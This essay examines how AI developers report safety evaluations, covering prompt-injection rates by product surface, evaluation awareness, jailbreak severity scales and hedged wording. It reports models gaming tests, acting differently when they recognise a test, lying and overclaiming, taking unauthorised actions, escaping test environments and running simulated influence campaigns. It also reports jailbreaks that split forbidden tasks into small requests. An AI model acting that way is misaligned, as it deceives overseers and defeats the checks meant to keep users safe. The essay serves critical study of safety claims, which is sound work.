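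This is a better argument than the companies made in 2025, because readers can see what Anthropic thinks the model can't do and why. But they still don't know what evidence would reverse the verdict. A rating of 4 from one expert might be enough, or it might take a whole panel. In June, Anthropic had already called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can be below CB-2 and still be dangerous.

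The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model is still far from the threshold. But the graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that it is closer than Claude Opus 5.5 was. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that this method would warn Anthropic before a model crosses CB-2.

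### A threshold inside the margin of error

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. Staff who used the model every day found that it wasn't close to replacing them, and the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them.

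METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, the best estimate is just below the threshold of 2, but the plausible range includes 2. A company with such an estimate can say it hasn't shown that the model crossed the threshold. To say the model is below the threshold, the company would need an estimate whose whole range is below 2.

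Companies also revise their thresholds. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Two models "below the threshold" may therefore have met different standards, though the revised threshold may well be an improvement.

### The STREAM comparison

STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its criteria cover how many questions a test has, how testers elicited the model's performance and graded its answers, how well humans did, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, not all of which apply to every test, and gave partial credit.

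OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests of o3, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test of Opus 4, and Google at most 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company could have improved its report by copying the others, because 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one of them on some test. For the virology test, for instance, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

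No company met the other seven criteria. None published a sample question or said what result would have changed its conclusion. None fully described how it elicited the model's abilities, so readers couldn't judge whether the tests had brought out the most the model could do.

These counts measure disclosure, so a company could score high by fully describing a bad test. Reed and colleagues also note that others might have marked some criteria differently, and that the three reports were among the most detailed of their time. They have the impression that reporting has improved over the years.

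Where secrecy is a concern, Reed and colleagues suggest removing the pathogen's name from a sample question. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, so they suggest showing these to an outside body that could confirm they were sound. A company could also publish in advance the kind of results that would suggest a higher risk, and explain later if it interpreted them differently, but the paper doesn't ask companies to commit to a fixed pass mark.

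### Inconclusive results

Companies sometimes judge that a test was inconclusive about whether a model has an ability. Anthropic reached this judgment after the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran influence campaigns on simulated social media.

Anthropic has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. A Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

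In the test, the model had to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks. It could create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track the results, while the simulation banned some accounts and limited how fast it could act. In one scenario it tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tried to inflame social divisions. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, and reported the median score at the hardest level:

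| Model, helpful-only version | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Social division, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

In July, Anthropic had written that Opus 5 "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 within the range associated with Tier 2, though it scored only 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 in the scenario about social division. The gap was 6 points in the one about voter suppression. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the test where the Tier 2 range begins, so a reader can't tell how far below it Opus 5 was.

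Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and its targets were simulated. The second reason applies only to the part of the definition about the model's effect on people. The test did measure whether the model could run a campaign from start to finish, and the model scored about as high as the test allows. A more informative verdict would have separated the two parts, reporting strong evidence that the model can run a campaign and none yet of its effect on people.

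The objection to Anthropic's decision is that a company should assume a model has reached any capability level it can't rule out. Anthropic follows this rule for known biological weapons in the same card, treating Mythos 5.1 as if it has the ability without being sure that it does. Anthropic doesn't explain why manipulation should be treated differently.

Anthropic's position has some merit. If every saturated test put a model in the highest tier, a model's tier would depend partly on how old the tests were, and companies might spend money and block legitimate users to prevent a danger that didn't exist. But if an inconclusive result has no consequences, a company can keep its models out of the higher tier by never building a better test. Provisionally assuming the higher tier would give the company a reason to build one, and the company could lower the rating if the new results were reassuring.

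How much this matters depends on what Anthropic would have done differently at Tier 2, and its discussion of the result doesn't say. Anthropic does say that it is strengthening its safeguards and that the fully trained model refused to take part in either scenario. Those refusals are evidence about safeguards, and both scenarios obviously violated Anthropic's policies. In separate tests with longer conversations about influence operations, 65% of the new model's responses were appropriate, down from 79% for the previous model.

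## Scope: which system was tested and under what conditions

The high scores on the simulated influence campaigns came from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, while the refusals came from the finished model. Anthropic reported both under one model name, but customers can use only one of those systems. The scope of a safety claim is the system, uses, risks and conditions to which it applies. A reader can work it out with five questions:

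1. Which version of the model did the testers use? It may be an early snapshot, a helpful-only version or the released model. Settings matter too, such as extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.
2. Which safeguards were on?
3. On which surface did the test take place? A surface is the setting in which an agent meets outside content, such as a browser, a code repository or a connected app.
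4. Which risk did the test address? A model that refuses to help criminals may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page.
5. How closely did the test resemble real use?

Even testers can be wrong about which configuration they tested. Gray Swan found that some of its results in earlier Anthropic system cards were mislabelled. A default setting had changed, so runs marked "without thinking" on several Claude 5 models had used thinking. Anthropic disclosed the error in its September system card and published results with the correct settings.

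### Claude Opus 4.8

Tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, show how much the surface and the safeguards matter. Anthropic reported these success rates for prompt injection in the model's system card, all with extended thinking on:

| Surface | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards on | Tries per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
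| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% | 10 |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 200 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 200 |

An attack on a scenario counts as successful if any try works. In the browser test with safeguards on, about six of nearly 1,300 tries succeeded (0.5%), spread over five of the 129 environments (3.9%). The 0.5% is the better guide to how often a single trap will work, while the 3.9% is more relevant to someone whose agent visits the same hostile page every day.

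The safeguards cut the per-attempt rate by a factor of about 60 in the browser, 3.4 in coding, and 1.4 in computer use. A customer who knows only that Opus 4.8 has safeguards against prompt injection therefore knows little about how well they work on any particular surface.

The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, such as Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, with their safeguards running. Many companies instead use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. VentureBeat reported that the model comes without those safeguards on the API, and advised buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. Anthropic says in the card only that it runs its injection detectors by default in "most" of its agentic products. For a company that builds a browser agent on the API, 31.5% is therefore a better starting point than 0.5%. The agent's actual rate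 may differ, because it will have its own instructions and permissions, and perhaps its own filters.

Published figures can also leave out the configuration that some customers of a finished product use. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's browser use in Cowork and reported 2.64% without injection safeguards and zero with auto mode. But Cowork always runs the injection detectors, even with auto mode off, so no Cowork customer can use the system that produced the 2.64% figure. Anthropic published no browser figure for customers who leave auto mode off.

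Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in the browser by reusing attacks developed against Opus 4.7, as it later did with Fable 5.1. It acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. VentureBeat quoted the Opus 4.8 figures correctly but wrongly reported that the attacker adapted in real time. The reuse also complicates the comparison between the two Opus models. Without safeguards, 40% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, but the attacks had been developed against that model.

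In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that its safeguards close the gap "in practice". Whether they do depends on where the model is used. With safeguards on, 2.09% of attacks in coding succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.43% against Opus 4.7. In computer use, the rates were 5.11% and 0.61%. In the browser, Opus 4.8 did better, at 0.5% compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.7, but it also did better there without safeguards. Later in the card, Anthropic called the coding result a slight regression and argued that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance between stopping attacks and raising false alarms.

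The summary also lists refusing malicious requests as an improvement. In coding, the refusal rate for such requests rose from 91% for Opus 4.7 to 95% for Opus 4.8. When the models operated a computer, the rate fell from 89% to 82%, the lowest of the four models tested.

### Fable and Mythos

In November, Anthropic again released Fable and Mythos as two products built on one model. Results about the model's capabilities usually apply to both products, but results about safeguards may not, because the products differ in their safeguards.

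When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour and that Fable 5's level "will be similar" because both use the same underlying model. But that model doesn't answer every request to Fable 5, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

In September, Anthropic tested the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with their classifiers on, in about 720 simulated investigations of each. Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 because the older models that stood in for it answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The difference was small, so the June prediction was probably about right, but Anthropic had to test the whole product to find that out.

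The June announcement also included a chart of cyberattack tasks on which Anthropic said its classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress. In that test, the system blocked flagged requests, whereas the product would have passed them to Opus 4.8. The testers also didn't try to evade the classifiers. Anthropic disclosed both conditions in the caption, and its statement about Fable 5 is accurate. But the chart doesn't show how far an attacker could get with Opus 4.8's answers.

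A claim about Mythos can also rest on tests of Fable. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on Gray Swan's newer prompt-injection benchmark. But Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, and an older model took over in 23% of the runs. Those takeovers probably made little difference, since attacks succeeded in 0.07% of the runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and 0.06% of the others.

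In the browser test, Opus 4.8 was the model running in 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards. It had taken over in 11% of attempts, and about one in six of those attempts succeeded. When no other model took over, fewer than one in a hundred did. A vetted customer whose version of Mythos 5.1 doesn't pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8 would have a different system, and possibly a safer one. The published rates can't show whether it is safer, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

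The product names don't always identify the system either. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. In different parts of the September card, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with no safeguards, the model on the API without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), or the model with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. Anthropic explains its usage in the relevant sections, but readers can easily misunderstand a Mythos result quoted on its own.

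### Agents built on someone else's model

The problem is greater when one company builds an agent on another company's model. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, examined what their developers had published by the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no data from outside testing for 23.

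Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. The Index found that browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64% compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also had the highest levels of autonomy.

Leon Staufer, who led the survey, argues that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. For example, a model may reliably ask permission before deleting files, but that doesn't protect the files if the agent's software approves every request automatically. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 has a similar limit, because the company mostly tested the model itself. It says the assessment doesn't cover differences in behaviour caused by changes to its apps.

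The Index measures disclosure, so some developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. Disclosure may also have improved during 2026. But a buyer can't use a result that the developer keeps private, and a good result for the underlying model doesn't replace a test of the system built on it.

### How closely a test resembles real use

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is one of the company's main sources of evidence about how a model behaves. A second AI model, the investigator, sets up a situation, plays the user and can simulate the results of tools. In some sessions, the model under test uses real tools in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios.

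Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots of the audit:

- The scenarios are not a sample of real use, and may unfold differently from real situations.
- Flaws in a sandbox can reveal to the model that it is in a test.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, in which a user may gradually talk a model into misbehaving.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents in a scenario, which may not reproduce how real agents interact.
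- Most investigations are in English, so the results give too little weight to misbehaviour that is more common in other languages.
- The audit doesn't look for subtle changes in a model's behaviour after a jailbreak.
- It needs more scenarios in which a task is impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox.

Some of these gaps are in work that Anthropic promotes the model for. The company reports that some of Mythos 5.1's largest improvements were in long agentic tasks, and it also tested how well the model works in a team of agents. Those abilities may make the model more useful in the situations that the audit covers least.

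Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate, but noted that its list of gaps omitted some known ones, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. This makes the audit unlikely to find them, which is a reason not to take a clean audit as evidence that they are absent. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the recent cases of models getting out of test environments.

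### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Its reasoning sometimes mentions the possibility of a test, but in other cases researchers find signs of this recognition only in the model's internal activity. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it. The snapshot behaved well, and at first neither side mentioned a test, but a tool that translates internal activity into text described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example".

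Models can also tell test transcripts from real ones. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 very consistently rated transcripts of real work at the company as more realistic than test transcripts, except for a narrow group of sandbox tests. When researchers altered Opus 4.8's internal activity to make the model less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately.

The latest results suggest that this awareness is growing. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and linked this to a specific choice it made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.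 Readers therefore can't use the 43% to correct the audit's scores, because they don't know whether the model behaved better or worse in those transcripts, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling models they are in a benchmark changes how often they cheat on a task designed to tempt them. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

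peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark, and peralice thought it lied and overclaimed about as often as Opus 5.5. The low rate on the traps may partly show that Fable 5.2 is good at recognising traps.

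If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a company's results can understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 10% of those it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of the company's test scenarios, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In real use, the rate will be 10% if the model never suspects a test.

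Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic found cases in which the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 appeared to treat its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. Such a model might be more careful with a real system, but only if it can tell the system is real. Anthropic now measures how often models do serious harm after deciding their situation isn't real, and Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5.

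These findings make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how a model behaves in situations it would not recognise as tests. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A company can reduce the uncertainty by running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test and publishing both rates. It can also monitor the model's real work, where such signs should be rarer.

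### When a limit is a fault

A company could fairly object that no test can cover every language, product and possible attack. If readers treated each admitted gap as a failure, companies would have good reason to stop admitting them.

A test's limited scope is a problem only when the conclusion covers more than the test did. To check this, a reader can add the answers to the five scope questions to the claim and see whether it still supports the conclusion.

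| Short claim | Claim with its scope | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed 0.5% of the time | In Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards and thinking on, 0.5% of prompt injections developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded | Keeping the safeguards on in Anthropic's browser products | Expecting the same rate from a browser agent built on the API |
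| Mythos 5.1 is slightly less aligned than Opus 5 | In about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, mostly in English and with few very long tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse | Comparing the two models in similar situations | Estimating how often Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in a month of work with other agents |

Rewriting a company's claim to include the test conditions can also strengthen it. In a week-long competition in May, Gray Swan's red-teamers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that lacked the extra protections Anthropic uses in its products, while rival models ran in their normal public configurations. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.8 was more robust than comparable rivals in this test, and the difference in safeguards could only have made that harder to achieve.

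Some safety claims don't give enough detail for a reader to work out their scope. For example, Google's claim of increased resistance for Gemini 3 doesn't specify the safeguards, the product surface or the test conditions, so a customer can't tell whether it applies to the product they plan to use.

A summary may not have room for all five answers, but it can include the one readers are most likely to get wrong. For example, Anthropic says in the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 card that it tested the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", so readers know that the results that follow describe the model without its usual protections.

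## Hedging: what qualifying words remove from a claim

Some qualifying words specify what a result covers, such as Anthropic's note about the missing safeguards in its tests of Opus 5.5. Others are much less informative, and a sentence with enough of them can be true whatever the tests found.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or narrows a claim. The linguist George Lakoff popularised the term in *Hedges* (1973), where he wrote of "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He noticed that "a penguin is sort of a bird" sounds about right, while "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin is simply a bird. A hedge therefore changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, as well as its tone.

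Ken Hyland studied biology papers for *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) and found that scientists hedge for several reasons. They write "partially" to describe a result more exactly, and "probably" to show how sure they are. They also write "the data suggest" because it commits them less to a conclusion than saying they believe it.

### What hedges do in safety claims

Companies use some hedges to state uncertainty. In the September card, Anthropic says it has "weak evidence" that Mythos 5.1 "may be harder to monitor". The word "may" could cover almost any probability, but by calling the evidence weak, Anthropic shows readers how much weight it gives its own finding.

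Other hedges narrow a claim. Anthropic wrote in July that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Because of the word "new", the sentence would still be true if Opus 5 had inherited every alignment fault of earlier models.

A company can also pass responsibility for a claim to someone else. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's tests "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Outside evidence is valuable, but findings can be consistent with an assessment and barely support it. Two heads in a row are consistent with a fair coin, and also with a two-headed coin. METR's findings support the rating only to the extent that METR would probably have found something different if the risk were high.

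Finally, some hedges leave nothing to test. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Only proof that this was impossible would show the warning to be false. Such wording is normal in a document meant to alert investors to risks, but they can't learn from it how likely the problem is.

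Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there is "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of one kind of catastrophe. Readers can examine the argument for that conclusion, but the phrase rules out only a risk of practically zero and a risk higher than the team would call very low. It gives no number, so readers can't tell where the team would set that upper limit.

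### Two tests for a hedged sentence

A reader can delete the hedge and ask whether the company had evidence for the stronger claim that remains. If it didn't, a hurried reader is likely to forget the hedge and remember more than the company showed.

The second test is to ask what finding would make the hedged sentence false. If no plausible finding would, the sentence contains very little information about the model.

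| Hedged phrase | Claim without the hedge | Evidence for the stronger claim | What would make the original false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties" | Opus 5 has no concerning alignment properties | No, since earlier models had known faults | A concerning behaviour that earlier models didn't have |
| Fable 5.1's safeguards are "designed to block" the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's | They block the same exchanges | Some, from Anthropic's own tests | Proof that Anthropic had a different aim |
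| Gemini 3 is Google's "most secure model yet" | Gemini 3 is secure | No figures in the announcement | An earlier Google model that was more secure, on a measure Google hasn't named |
| OpenAI's models are "on the cusp of" helping novices create known biological threats | They can already help novices | Not enough, in OpenAI's view | Models that are far from this ability, or already have it |

"Designed to" describes a safeguard's purpose, so the claim can be true even if the safeguard fails every day. In this case Anthropic could have given readers something to check by citing test results. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's test of whether they flag harmful cyber requests, and they were about as robust as Fable 5's against an automated attacker.

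The same words can be useful when a company spells out the design. In a post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists what its classifiers should block, such as ransomware and exploit development, and what they should allow, such as debugging and fixing known flaws. It also admits that the classifiers block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A user whose debugging request is blocked can tell from the list that the system made a mistake, even if Anthropic expected some such mistakes.

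"On the cusp of" does better on the second test than it may seem to. It places the models just below a threshold, which OpenAI said it expected them to cross in the near future. If several much stronger models had then come no closer to it, the phrase would have looked wrong. A date would have made the forecast easier to check.

The first test also works in reverse, by adding a hedge that a company left out. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic openly inferred this from the model the two share, but "will" presented the inference as certain. "Should be similar" would have matched the evidence better.

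### "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak"

Anthropic uses this sentence about Fable 5.1 in its September card and says it remains true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. The sentence's meaning depends on a draft scale that Anthropic published after it made Fable 5 available again in the summer. The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

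Raters score a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

They add the scores to get a level, and the highest totals count as critical, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic may raise the level if it thinks the total understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated informational, whatever its other scores would have been.

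The following cases use invented scores. Suppose that each measure runs from 0 to 4, that a jailbreak is critical if its total is 14 or more, and that Anthropic doesn't raise any of the levels.

| What Anthropic has found | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | | | | | | Yes |
| A public technique that adds nothing to existing tools | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0 | Yes |
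| A powerful, easy and public technique for one family of attacks | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| A powerful, broad and public technique that needs an expert user | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| A powerful, broad and easy technique that a trusted tester has kept secret | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| The same technique after someone publishes it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | No |

The sentence is true in the first five cases, although the danger differs enormously between them. In the last two, neither the model nor the technique has changed. It makes sense to measure discoverability, because a secret technique does less harm than a public one, but it means a leak can make a jailbreak critical overnight.

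A rating can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, and the same jailbreak would rate zero. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also means that as rival models improve, a company can report less severe jailbreaks without improving its safeguards.

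Without the words "critical severity", the claim would be "we have not found evidence of a jailbreak", which Anthropic would have had trouble defending. Anthropic argued that one of the 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs only identified and patched a flaw. It argued that in the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into small requests that its policy allows. Whether those ten count as jailbreaks depends on whether one judges each request alone or the whole plan.

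Deleting "we have not found evidence of" as well would leave a claim that no critical jailbreak exists. Anthropic doesn't promise that, because it accepts that jailbreaking these safeguards is possible.

The second test shows that the original sentence would be false only if Anthropic knew of a critical jailbreak when it published the card. A critical jailbreak that an attacker had found and kept secret wouldn't make it false, and neither would any number of jailbreaks rated only high. Outsiders couldn't check the sentence without a list of the jailbreaks Anthropic had rated.

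Fable 5 shows how much a qualifying word can leave room for. A jailbreak of that model prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. In September, Anthropic still said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5. That can be true despite the export controls, since the technique may have scored low on one of the measures, or officials may have judged the danger differently. But a reader who took "no critical jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak that would alarm a government" would have been wrong.

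None of this is evidence that Anthropic knows of a jailbreak just below the severity threshold for Fable 5.1. It could have written the same sentence after finding nothing. A severity scale is better than treating every jailbreak as equally bad. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects that jailbreaks "are not going away" and wants the US government to assess how severe each one is. Anthropic could make its sentence much more useful by naming the highest severity level it has found.

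### When finding nothing is informative

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent, but only in proportion to how likely the search was to find it. Catching nothing after a month of setting traps in a kitchen is much stronger evidence that there are no mice than seeing none at a glance.

Let *P* be the chance, before the search, that a critical jailbreak exists. Let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it did. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one exists after a search that found nothing is:

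*P*(1 − *d*) / [*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)]

The table shows the result for two starting points.

| Chance that the search would find an existing jailbreak (*d*) | Chance one exists, starting from 50% | Chance one exists, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The right-hand column suits a broad claim better, such as that a model has no serious jailbreak of any kind. Researchers have broken most safeguards they have studied closely, so a reader should start with a high *P*. Even if a search with a 90% chance of success then found nothing, the probability that a jailbreak exists would still be close to 50%. A critical jailbreak has to meet more conditions, so a lower starting *P* is reasonable.

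The hard part is estimating *d*, the chance that testing would find a jailbreak if one exists. If a jailbreak were as hard to find as the serious attack on Anthropic's production classifiers, 74 hours of testing would have about a 4% chance of finding it. Finding nothing in that time would lower an initial 50% probability that such a jailbreak exists only to 49%. Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 raise the chance of detection, but we can't tell by how much from the total hours and prompts.

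A company can measure *d* by planting a fault and seeing whether testers find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did something similar at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. If it had been the only team, it could truthfully have reported that it found no evidence of a hidden objective.

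The same formula applies to Anthropic's clean monitoring record for Mythos 5.1. If the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones, *d* is lower, and the record should reassure readers less.

### How people understand "low" and "unlikely"

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

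Experiments have since found similar disagreement among ordinary readers. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing terms such as "very unlikely", which US intelligence agencies define by numerical ranges. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time on average without the definitions, and 66% when the range followed the term in brackets. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up didn't help much, so a company that defines its terms in a separate document shouldn't expect readers to know them.

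Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%. Readers generally took its terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Numerical ranges again brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

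People may overestimate small risks even more. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told heart patients about two side effects of a drug. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average. Those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at about 2%, which was much closer but still about 50 times too high.

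Harris and Corner (2011) found in *Communicating environmental risks* that people interpret the same word as a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome. A reader may therefore think an "unlikely" catastrophe is more probable than an "unlikely" inconvenience, although a company would probably require a much lower probability before calling a catastrophe unlikely.

"Low risk" is also ambiguous because risk usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A one in 1,000 chance of a disaster and a one in three chance of a minor fault might both be "low". This is partly why Anthropic's changes of label for alignment risk are hard to interpret. In June, Anthropic corrected "low" to "very low" in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that even the company's own editors can confuse neighbouring labels.

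Such words are even harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The phrase describes a model that is seriously misaligned across many situations without the company having noticed. Anthropic rates this possibility as unlikely in two of its four supporting claims and somewhat unlikely in the other two, so the conclusion is stronger than any of them.

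That can be legitimate. Suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would lower a 50% chance to the corresponding figure. If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to about 0.2%. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, the chance stays near 10%. Anthropic's lines of evidence partly overlap, because more than one depends on the company's ability to notice misbehaviour. If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could have seen how much independence it was assuming.

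A company may reasonably object to putting a single figure on a catastrophe that has never happened, because "0.2%" would look far more precise than it is. That objection doesn't apply to a range. If a team can't say whether "very unlikely" means less than 10% or less than 0.1%, readers should know that too.

### The case for hedging

A company that is 90% sure of something should say so. Suppose two companies each publish 20 safety claims and are 90% sure of each one. Each company will probably be wrong about twice, but only one of them includes the word "probably" in its claims. If readers treat that word as a sign of weakness, they will trust the other company more, although it knows no more and has overstated all 20 claims, and other companies will learn to leave the word out.

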